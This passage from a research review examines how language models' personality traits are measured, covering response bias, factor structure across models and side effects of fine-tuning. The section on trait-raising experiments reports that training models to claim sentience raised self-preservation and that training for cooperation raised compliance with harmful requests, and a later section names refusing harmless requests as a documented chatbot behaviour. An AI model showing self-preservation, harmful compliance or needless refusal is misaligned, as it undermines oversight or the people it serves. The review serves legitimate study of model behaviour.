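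An instruction to answer as a human is much weaker than one to answer as someone with depression. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, many said they were simulating an emotionally balanced person, which does not fit the idea that the word "human" made them answer neurotically. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer. The two studies also used different languages and mostly different models, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most. Giving the same models both tests, with and without the instruction to be human, would separate the effect of the test from that of the prompt.

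### Wording and the order of options

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) measured how often models change their answers for reasons unrelated to personality. They tested eight models, seven of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and made three kinds of change. The table shows the average percentage of answers that differed.

| Test | New prompt template | Reversed order of options | Paraphrased item |
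|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 37% | 62% | 23% |
| IPIP-NEO | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| TRAIT | 32% | 34% | 25% |

Lee and colleagues' own test, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions about specific situations, such as whether to invite a friend on a walk. Each question offers two answers typical of a high level of the trait and two typical of a low level. The results were much less sensitive to the order of the options, perhaps because TRAIT asks about choices instead of self-descriptions. However, a yes/no self-description test they also tried had an order-sensitivity figure of 37%, so having fewer possible scores probably explains much of the improvement.

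These percentages count changed answers, which don't always change a trait score because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. But if a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, or the higher number, its answers will shift in the same direction on every item, and averaging over hundreds of questions may not remove the error.

### Six models and a claim about architecture

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why some models have similar profiles. They gave the BFI-2 to one model from each of six families, at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The models differed significantly on four traits but not on neuroticism. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Gemma 9B and Mistral 7B formed a cluster, and Llama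 3 8B was next to StripedHyena 7B. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou attribute the groupings to training data and architecture, particularly differences in attention mechanism and vocabulary size.

One model per family isn't enough to support a claim about architecture, because each of the six also had its own training data and post-training, and either could explain a difference that the study attributes to attention. The clusters don't fit the architectural explanation well either. According to the paper, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both use grouped-query attention, but they fell in different clusters, and Llama's neighbour was StripedHyena, whose architecture is the most unusual of the six. The paper also treats the positions of Qwen and StripedHyena at opposite ends of the tree diagram as a sign that they are the least alike. But only the height at which two branches join shows how different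 they are, because branches can be flipped left to right without changing the diagram's meaning.

One of the six, Gryphe's MythoMax L2 13B, could have provided a small test of inheritance. The "L2" in its name points to Llama 2, which has a 13-billion-parameter version. MythoMax did not group with Llama 3 8B, and fell between the Gemma–Mistral cluster and Qwen. This is weak evidence against inheritance because Meta did not build Llama 3 on Llama 2's weights. The useful comparison would have been with Llama 2 13B, which the study did not include.

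Tosato and colleagues used a better design for this purpose, testing several sizes of model in each family. In every family, larger models were more agreeable and conscientious in the assistant role, and their answers varied less when the question order changed. Researchers therefore need to account for size before concluding that two models resemble each other because of their family. Two large models from different developers may have more similar profiles than a large and a small model from the same developer.

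### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues asked what the differences between models consist of. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary. They presented each item in a new chat at temperature zero, and compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people.

They assume that an answer combines a trait, a response bias and random error:

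*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, *b*ᵢ is the bias and εᵢⱼ is the error. The keying *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, whereas a positive bias raises both. If *F* and *R* are the respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any reversal for scoring, then

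estimated trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

estimated bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Suppose a model's average answer is 3.8 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. On average, it agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. The estimated trait is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, which is barely extraverted, and the bias is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give this model an extraversion score of 3.8, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and make it look introverted. These two scores differ by 1.2 points, which is twice the bias.

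The same reasoning provides a test for a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average will have a low reverse average, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in models and people on every trait:

| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
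|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under the response model, the covariance between the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With little random error left in the averages, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents. This share was 84% in models and 9% in people for neuroticism, and 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people across the five traits.

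Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, which reflects only response bias. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. The confidence intervals were calculated as if the remaining models were independent, but many are related, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Still, the gap between models and people is so large that a smaller effective sample would hardly account for it.

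The bias pushed some models towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. In surveys of people, the best-known response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its effect. Models share no such tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others "no" on questions of logic. These differences make it hard to attribute the bias to a habit of pleasing users, which post-training might give to all models.

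### Another explanation for the positive correlations

A model might instead misunderstand reverse-keyed items. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as survey respondents, finds that every model tested distinguishes forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people do. It concludes that misresponse to reversed and negated items fits this pattern better than a general tendency to agree.

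Meyer and colleagues' estimates for a single trait can't distinguish these two causes. If a model with a true agreeableness of 4 answers every reverse-keyed item as though it were forward-keyed, both averages are 4. The formulas then give a trait of 3 and a bias of +1, even though the +1 comes from the model's real trait. If many models did this, their forward and reverse averages would correlate positively because of their traits.

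But the two explanations predict different patterns across traits. If the same model had a true neuroticism of 2, misreading the items would produce an apparent bias of −1 on that trait. A genuine preference for one end of the scale would produce a bias with the same sign on both traits. Meyer and colleagues report that a model's bias is stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire, which suggests a genuine preference. When they repeated the analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08. Misreading may well contribute, especially in small models, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

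### Balanced questionnaires and apparent reliability

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, some of them questionnaires and others choices between gambles. For gambles, the equivalent of reverse keying is to make option A the risky one in some problems and option B in others. Across these instruments and the five Big Five scales, the models' answers appeared less reliable when the share of reverse-keyed items, which went up to one half, was larger. The correlation between that share and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

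On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. On balanced questionnaires, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −.52.

The response model shows why this happens. Once the scorer has reversed the answers to reverse-keyed items, a positive bias raises the scores on some items and lowers them on others. If *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items on a long scale, the average covariance between two items is approximately

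σ²(trait) + (1 − 2*p*)² × σ²(bias).

If a scale has no reverse-keyed items, the bias adds fully to the average covariance between items, making them look as if they measured a shared trait. Reversing half the items removes this contribution. If bias makes up 85% of the systematic variance, balancing the scale removes 85% of the average covariance. For people, the bias share is about 13%, so most of the covariance remains. On a short balanced scale, the average can even be negative, because each item has one more partner with the opposite keying than with the same keying.

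Meyer and colleagues checked whether this depended on the prompt. They showed or hid earlier questions, read the answers from text or from probabilities, and reversed the order of the response options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. They ran the proprietary models in only one of these.

The formula also shows that the bias has little effect on total scores from balanced questionnaires such as the IPIP-NEO. A bias of *b* changes a respondent's average score by (1 − 2*p*)*b*, where *p* is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale has 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60, so a bias of 0.6 raises the score by only 0.06 points. However, models differ little in the traits this questionnaire measures, so small errors can easily change which of two models scores higher.

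This also helps reconcile the result with the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for the same questionnaire. They compared a model's answers under different biographies, which gave it different characters to express, while Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of different models. Bias alone could hardly have produced an alpha above .90 on a nearly balanced scale, so the instruction-tuned models must have responded to the content of the items. Models can do this and still differ little in their default personalities.

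The alphas of .75 to .89 that Fedorinina and colleagues report on the BFI-2 are harder to reconcile. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and they did not give the models individual biographies. Their models were mostly larger and newer than the typical model in Meyer and colleagues' panel. Each model also received the whole questionnaire at once, so it could keep its answers consistent. Capable models may answer balanced questionnaires coherently under these conditions. Separate estimates of trait and bias for the 22 models would help show whether they do.

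### How far the result reaches

Meyer and colleagues' variance shares describe differences between models, so they can't be used to detect a trait that all models have in common. If all 56 models had a true agreeableness of 4.5, the trait variance would be zero and the bias share would be 100%, even though every model was agreeable. But the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that most models in this panel had no strong personality, at least by this questionnaire. Tosato and colleagues' results suggest that this may not hold for larger models.

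Most of the panel were small open models, and half of those had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the relation was not significant for any trait. The size of the bias averaged 0.23 in proprietary models and 0.48 in open ones, across the personality and risk instruments on which the researchers could compare forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In the personality data, the proprietary models had as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

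Meyer and colleagues emphasise a less favourable comparison, with the average human profile, which has a bias of only 0.09. They note that averaging over thousands of people removes random error. But it also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so comparing the models with the median person seems fairer. The ten proprietary models, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4, still gave a positive correlation between forward and reverse averages. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about leading models, and the researchers treat the result as descriptive.

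Models still differ after response bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, funny or masculine they are. They divided the variance in the 74.9 million ratings into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, its particular response to a word, and random noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender.

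These responses were also consistent across qualities. A model's unusual ratings on thirteen of the word scales predicted its unusual ratings on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as another model's did, measured by the share of variance explained. Some of the 16.9% may still reflect how models use a scale. The calculation removes a constant preference for high or low numbers, but a model that avoids extreme ratings will rate exciting words too low and calm words too high, and this counts as a particular response to those words. This possibility should be taken seriously because *Probable but Not Valid* found that GPT-5.4-mini chose an extreme answer only 2.4% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

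### Whether bias runs in families

A stable bias towards high or low answers can make two models look related. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, which is unevenly keyed, a bias of +0.5 raises average scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness by 0.1 and for intellect by 0.2, lowers emotional stability by 0.3 and leaves extraversion unchanged. If two models differ from the rest of their group only in a stronger bias towards high answers, their centred profiles will correlate at exactly 1, even if one has twice the bias of the other. A third model with an unusually low bias would correlate with both at −1.

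A bias can differ from the average in only two directions, so unrelated models would often match in this way by chance. Related models would match more often if they tend to share a direction.

None of these studies tests whether related models share a bias. Meyer and colleagues count different sizes from the same family as separate respondents and leave the effects of architecture and design to future work. The five models in their study that gave the same answer to every item came from five different developers. One was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but the larger Llama models tested did vary their answers, so at least this extreme bias does not affect a whole family. We can infer little from this about milder biases. Kriegmair and Wulff included two sizes each of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but they did not report whether models from the same family predict each other's unusual ratings better than unrelated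 models do.

Both groups have released their data, so researchers could run the family-label shuffling test on the models' biases. Estimating trait and bias separately for a teacher and its student, before and after distillation, would show whether the student moved towards the teacher in the trait or only in how it uses the scale.

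## Whether traits go together in the same way in different models

Talkative people also tend to be assertive and energetic, so psychologists group these traits under extraversion. If traits went together in the same way in every language model, the models might seem to share a character. Researchers look for such groupings with factor analysis, and the results depend heavily on what makes the respondents differ from one another.

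### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per respondent and one column per item, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. The next step is to look for a few unobserved dimensions, the factors, that could produce those correlations. With a single factor, each standardised answer is

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ*f* + εⱼ,

where *f* is the respondent's position on the factor, λⱼ is the loading of item *j* and εⱼ is whatever is specific to that item. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of .8, .7 and .6 should therefore correlate at .56, .48 and .42. The analyst works backwards from the observed correlations to the loadings that fit them best, and adds more factors if one isn't enough.

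To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Many sets of axes fit the same correlations equally well, so researchers then usually rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret, preferably so that each item loads mainly on one factor. Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis, but it finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture the most variance, without setting aside the variance specific to each item.

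In a table of trait scores for language models, each row may be a different model, a character played by one model, or a modified version of one model. Factor analysis can give different factors for these tables even when the questionnaire is the same. Kindness and honesty might go together across fictional characters because writers often make villains both cruel and deceitful, but across released models because some developers train harder for both.

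### The search for the human five factors

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) looked for the Big Five in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers collected 100 completed BFI-2 questionnaires from each model in each of three setups. In the first two, they gave the model a short persona, such as someone who loves to hike. The model answered the items in separate chats in one setup and in a single chat in the other. In the third, the researchers fixed the model's first answer instead of giving it a persona.

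When people take this questionnaire, its items form five distinct groups, and within each group the reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction from the forward-keyed items. None of the models reproduced this pattern in any setup. GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent, and Llama 2's answers in the third setup formed two components instead of five.

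*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* reached the same conclusion with a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the data fit a structure that assigns items to factors in advance. The 2024 study gave personas to OpenAI models and found that their answers did not fit the Big Five structure, most likely because the traits correlated too strongly with each other.

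Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis unsuitable for their persona data because they had reused the same biographies across many versions of the prompt, so the data did not vary as randomly as data from separate individuals would. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 13 models whose answers were suitable for it. The five factors were clearer in some models than in others, but for the flagship models, scores on these factors correlated strongly with ordinary trait scores.

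The failures may therefore have more to do with the personas than with the models. A line about hiking gives a model little information about how neurotic or conscientious its character should be. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, also found that persona descriptions reproduce the human structure only weakly, and tried supplying the missing information directly. They left the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B unchanged and trained a small added component that takes a person's five trait scores as input and adjusts the model's answers to match that person's. They trained it on 15,775 people's answers to 30 questionnaire items. They created artificial respondents by drawing new sets of trait scores from the human distribution.

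Milano and Marocco kept the answers to 20 items out of training. On those items, the artificial respondents' factors matched the human ones with an average congruence of about .85, roughly double what persona prompts achieved. On a different questionnaire, the BFI-2, congruence was about .80. Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity, because the trait scores came from a factor analysis of human answers to all 50 items and the correlations between traits were built in. But this makes the result more useful for judging whether models share ancestry. Two models from different developers acquired similar factor structures because both received the same human data, so models can have similar structures without shared ancestry.

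A model can also reproduce the human pattern without expressing a personality of its own. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) analysed a table in which each row was a story writer whose personality a language model had described. Five factors similar to the Big Five accounted for 74.3% of the variance. These factors summarise what the model has learned about how people's traits go together, and it could have learned this from almost any large body of text.

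### One component across 50 models

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, mental health and political attitudes. Each request contained one item and did not specify who was answering. Because the human scoring key might not suit models, they calculated one score per questionnaire from the main factor in the models' own answers. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores, with each model as one row of the data.

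The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. With random scores for 50 models, the first component would account for about 8%. It would account for 47.1% if every pair of questionnaires correlated with the same strength, about .46. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including tests of empathy, mindfulness and difficulties with emotions, correlated with the first component at more than .50 in absolute value.

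Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as willingness to claim experience. Three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, rated about 300 items on six properties. Agreement with items about inner life was associated with a high score on the component (*r* = .225), and agreement with socially desirable items was associated with a low score (*r* = −.385). Both associations held when the analysis included the other properties. A model that scores high on the component therefore tends to report feelings and bodily sensations and to describe itself less flatteringly.

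This interpretation leaves much unexplained, since all six properties together account for only 22.1% of the variation between items in how they relate to the component. The interns also barely agreed on which items depend on living in the human world, so it remains possible that models differ in their willingness to claim to have a human life in general. One of the items most strongly related to the component (+.809), "I consider the people I work with to be my friends", concerns circumstances more than feelings.

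A second prompt, which asked the models to answer as a typical human, provides further support. Under this prompt, the models disagreed much less on some items, including ones about mental imagery and inner speech. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's original answers to the items where disagreement fell, weighted by the size of the fall, and this average correlated with the component at .864. But every weight was positive, so a model that tends to choose high numbers regardless of the item would also get a high average. Such response bias is a serious alternative explanation, given how much of it Meyer and colleagues found in their 56 models. It can't be the whole explanation, because some items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated strongly with the component in the opposite direction. None of the six rated properties records whether an item is reverse-keyed, so the size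 of the bias remains unclear.

Missing answers may also make the models least likely to claim experience look more typical than they are. These models may refuse to answer questions about their feelings, and the analysis then gives them the average score for those items. Only 3.2% of the answers used in the scores were missing, so the overall effect is probably small.

Models from the same provider can score very differently on this component, even when their names are similar. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54. The standard deviation of the scores is about 4.6, so these gaps are roughly 2.6 and 2.8 standard deviations. Two models chosen at random would typically differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. Plisiecki and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate large differences, so gaps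 this large may not be typical of models from the same provider. The study's data can't show whether the differences come from training or from how the providers run the models.

A dominant component also makes profile correlations easier to misread. If two models both lie two standard deviations above average on this component and have nothing else in common, the congruence coefficient between their centred profiles would still be about .78, because the component affects so many of the 45 scores. A long list of questionnaires can therefore provide much less evidence of a special relationship between two models than its length suggests. Subtracting both the group average and the component from each profile would help show whether the models are still alike.

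These results describe a single group of 50 models. Researchers have to compare groups to find out whether the pattern repeats. Contreras did this by leaving out one developer's models at a time, and most of the five factors still appeared.

### Raising one trait at a time

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one trait at a time in three models and measured how other traits changed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The 24 traits included agreeableness, narcissism, power-seeking and caring about the user.

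They used up to four methods on each model. Two changed only the prompt, either by instructing the model to show the trait or by including eight example answers that showed it. The other two changed the weights. In fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 50 example answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward based on an LLM judge's rating of how strongly they showed the trait. The same judge, GPT-5.6-luna, rated each altered model's answers to test questions for all 24 traits. A side effect is the change in a trait's score relative to the unaltered model, in standardised units.

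Side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait, and some were surprising. Fine-tuning the models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average. Fine-tuning them to be cooperative raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered caring about the user by 0.52.

The average correlation between two models' side effects from fine-tuning was .69. Hunter and colleagues also checked how well one model's side effects could be predicted from those of the other models, using the same method throughout:

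| Method of raising the trait | Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron | .83 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | All three | .71 |
| Reinforcement learning | All three | .63 |
| Examples in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B and its base model | .54 |

The pattern of side effects depended more on the training method than on the model. The side effects of fine-tuning correlated at .71 between different models, while those of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlated at only .42 within the same model. If the pattern reflected a model's character, it should persist when the method changes. So if a teacher and a student show the same side effects, the most likely reason is that the researchers altered both in the same way.

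Next, Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis for each model, using 19 of the traits. The rows were the 73 to 89 altered versions of that model. They kept three factors:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk and power-seeking
- agreeableness and caring about the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

Each model's factors matched the average of the other two models' factors with a congruence of at least .92. When the researchers shuffled the scores, 95% of the congruences were below .58, so the match is much closer than chance would produce. The number of factors is less certain, because parallel analysis supported three for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers used just the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait.

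Some of the agreement in side effects between models may be unrelated to the traits. Fine-tuning can change a model's scores whichever trait it targets, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average side effects moved scores towards those of its base model (*r* = .88), as though any fine-tuning undid some of the post-training. Across the three models, the average side effects of the other fine-tuning runs predicted those of a new run at .58. The factor analysis removes this drift by subtracting each method's average side effects, but the .69 figure includes it. If the models drift in similar ways, that figure overstates how similarly traits go together in them.

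The models also learned from identical example answers, written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer meant to show cooperation might also be curt or overconfident, and all three models would learn those traits too. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the answers from properties of the models. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because each model learns from its own answers, and the models still agreed at .63. But all the experiments relied on one judge. If it tends to rate agreeable answers as kind, the two traits will go together in every model. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave very similar ratings (*r* = .92), but two LLM judges may make the same mistakes.

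In a smaller experiment, the effect of fine-tuning varied with the model that supplied the answers. Using an earlier version of their tests, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from each of three other models, without trying to raise any trait. They then compared the changes in Llama's traits with the original differences between Llama and the other model. The correlation was .90 for Qwen3-8B, .71 for GPT-4.1-mini and .38 for a Nemotron model (no better than chance). These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because both sets of differences subtract the same scores for the original Llama, so any error in those scores appears in both.

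### Induced changes and differences between models

The side effects show how one trait changes when a researcher raises another in the same model, but not which traits go together among models as their developers release them. Similarly, a drug might lower both blood pressure and heart rate in every patient, even if patients with high blood pressure don't generally have fast heart rates.

Side effects of fine-tuning can also run in only one direction. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A correlation across released models would not show this difference, because it is the same whichever trait comes first. In general, the effect of fine-tuning for trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of fine-tuning for B on A (*r* = .18).

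This may be one reason human trait correlations predicted the side effects only weakly, at .32. Hunter and colleagues did not have a measured human correlation for every pair of traits. They matched the traits to the closest human ones and had Claude Opus 5.5 produce a full set of predictions from a summary of published research. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from Claude's estimates.

Hunter and colleagues describe the .32 correlation with human predictions as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models agree with each other at only .69. This is generous, because correcting for the models' imperfect agreement gives a correlation of .32/√.69, or about .39, between the human predictions and what the models have in common. Squaring that shows that the human pattern accounts for roughly 15% of the variance that the models share. They also attribute the part that the models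 don't share to the individual models, but they ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of it must be random variation between runs.

### How independent the three models are

Since Qwen3.5-9B and its base model share their pretraining, the comparison with Nemotron matters most. But Nemotron was also trained on text generated by Qwen models. According to NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used versions of Qwen3-235B to generate questions on economics and logic for Nemotron's pretraining data. For fine-tuning, NVIDIA recorded another Qwen3 model and a MiniMax model working on programming tasks, and used models from the DeepSeek, GLM and gpt-oss families to generate other data.

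The ordinary chat data are probably the most relevant to personality. NVIDIA reused the chat data from a smaller model, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the models that wrote them: gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-235B, which answered prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations. The model that scored Nemotron's answers during reinforcement learning was also a copy of Qwen3-235B, which NVIDIA had trained further on human preferences. Nemotron is therefore partly a distilled student of Qwen3, although it had several other teachers. Hunter and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, which is from a later generation than Qwen3, so Nemotron is only indirectly related to the model they tested.

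The results from the three models therefore can't count as three independent confirmations, but common descent doesn't explain them well either. The highest agreement in the table, .83, is between the two models from different developers, and the lowest, .54, is between Qwen3.5-9B and its own base model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different methods and examples in the prompt failed to raise the intended trait in 6 of 24 attempts with Qwen3.5-9B. Comparing all three pairs of models under a single method would be more informative. If ancestry matters, Qwen3.5-9B and its base model should agree more with each other than either does with Nemotron.

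### Predicting trait correlations from meaning

Traits might go together in the same way in unrelated models simply because the models all understand the words. "I worry a lot" and "I am often anxious" mean nearly the same thing, so a respondent who agrees with one will usually agree with the other.

In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a language model to predict the correlation between people's answers to two questionnaire items from the items' text. In a preregistered test on new items, its predictions correlated with the observed correlations at .59 for single items and .84 for whole scales. Whole scales are easier to predict, probably because averaging over many items cancels some of the errors.

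The figure of .84 overstates what meaning alone can do, because the model had been trained on human correlations. For whole scales, it also required information about which items were reverse-keyed. General-purpose measures of meaning do less well. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) represented each item of a 50-item Big Five questionnaire by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between two items' embeddings correlated at .46 with the similarity between people's answers to them. A factor analysis of the embeddings matched the human factor well for openness (congruence of .92) but much less well for agreeableness (.52). One problem is that the embeddings did not capture opposite meanings. Oppositely keyed items for the same trait, which people tend to answer in opposite ways, were about as similar to each other as items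 for different traits (.58 and .57).

*Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires* (Kainz, Labek and Viviani, 2026) compared the traits in two questionnaires that 502 people had filled in. Similarity of meaning accounted for between almost none and 49% of the variance in how strongly the traits correlated, depending on the language model used to measure it. A correlation of .84 would correspond to 71% of the variance.

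General-purpose chatbots can also predict how personality items correlate. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did this better than most laypeople and academic experts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave various models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them fill in nine other scales as those people. The correlations between the scales closely resembled the human ones. So a capable model from any developer can produce realistic trait correlations when the prompt describes its character in enough detail.

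This explanation could account for the high agreement between Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron when both received the same instruction to show a trait, but it doesn't explain why a single component dominates when 50 models answer without a specified identity. Those models presumably understand the questionnaires about as well as the ones that reproduce human correlations in role-play, so understanding the items evidently doesn't determine how models differ by default.

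Similarity in meaning between the trait definitions also doesn't seem to explain most of the side effects of fine-tuning. When Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions and judging instructions but not the results, its best forecasts correlated with the side effects at about .35. This is an indirect test, because forecasting the results of training is harder than recognising that two descriptions mean similar things. A more direct test would measure the similarity between definitions and check how well it predicts the side effects.

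Two models can have identical trait correlations but different profiles, though an unusual relation between traits could be better evidence that one model descends from another. Caring about the user fell after cooperation training, which is unusual by human standards, but the training answers may have caused this, and they were the same for all three models. Such a side effect would suggest a teacher's influence if it also appeared in the student but not in unrelated models trained on the same answers by the same method.

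## Traits read from behaviour and from internal activity

Models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour poorly in several studies, which compared the two in groups of 11 to 25 models. A questionnaire is therefore not a reliable substitute for observing how a model behaves, and a student that has copied its teacher's answers may not have copied its manner.

### A questionnaire written for language models

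One possible reason for the poor match is that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. A chatbot doesn't go to parties, so an item about being the life of the party may not measure anything in it. Contreras instead started from behaviours that researchers have documented in chatbots, such as flattering agreement, hedging and refusing harmless requests. The 300 items cover 12 topics, each with 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios. A typical statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The 25 models answered each item in a separate chat.

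A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best.

| Factor | Statements | What a high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapting to the user and engaging with them |
| Deference | 26 | keeping to the request and withholding judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | caution, and refusing ambiguous requests |
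| Boldness | 10 | originality, confidence and strong opinions |
| Verbosity | 19 | disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help |

When Contreras left out one developer at a time, at least 90 of the 100 statements always stayed with their original factor. Verbosity was the only factor that changed markedly, and this happened when OpenAI's four models were left out. The reason may be GPT-5.4 Nano, whose self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below the average. No other model was more than 1.5 below, so GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for over half of the variance in those scores.

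A larger problem is that the scoring key counts all the statements within each final factor in the same direction, although about half of the original statements were reverse-keyed. Agreeing with any responsiveness or deference statement lowers the score for that factor, and agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity statement raises it. Some of these statements contradict each other. For example, a model gets a higher boldness score for agreeing that it reminds users that individual situations differ, and for agreeing that it states things "plainly without qualifying language".

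A model that prefers high numbers will therefore seem less responsive and less deferential, and more guarded, bold and verbose. The three strongest correlations between the factors all fit this pattern: −.64 between deference and guardedness, −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and +.43 between responsiveness and deference. A preference for high numbers couldn't produce five separate factors by itself, so the content of the statements must matter too. Contreras acknowledges the lack of balance for boldness and verbosity, but the problem also affects the other three factors.

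Models that scored high on the statements about a topic did not tend to score high on the multiple-choice scenarios about the same topic (average correlation −.07). The questionnaire may therefore fail to predict behaviour partly because it doesn't measure the five traits well, even though its statements concern things chatbots do.

### Self-descriptions against people's ratings

To observe behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday messages, five times each. One user asks when the Roman Empire fell, and another asks what the model thinks of their plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. The LLM judges rated all 2,500 answers, and the 151 people rated 300 of them, with a median of 37 human ratings per model. For each factor, the raters rated their agreement with one statement about the answer. Contreras randomly reversed the wording of these statements, so a habit of agreeing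 should largely cancel out.

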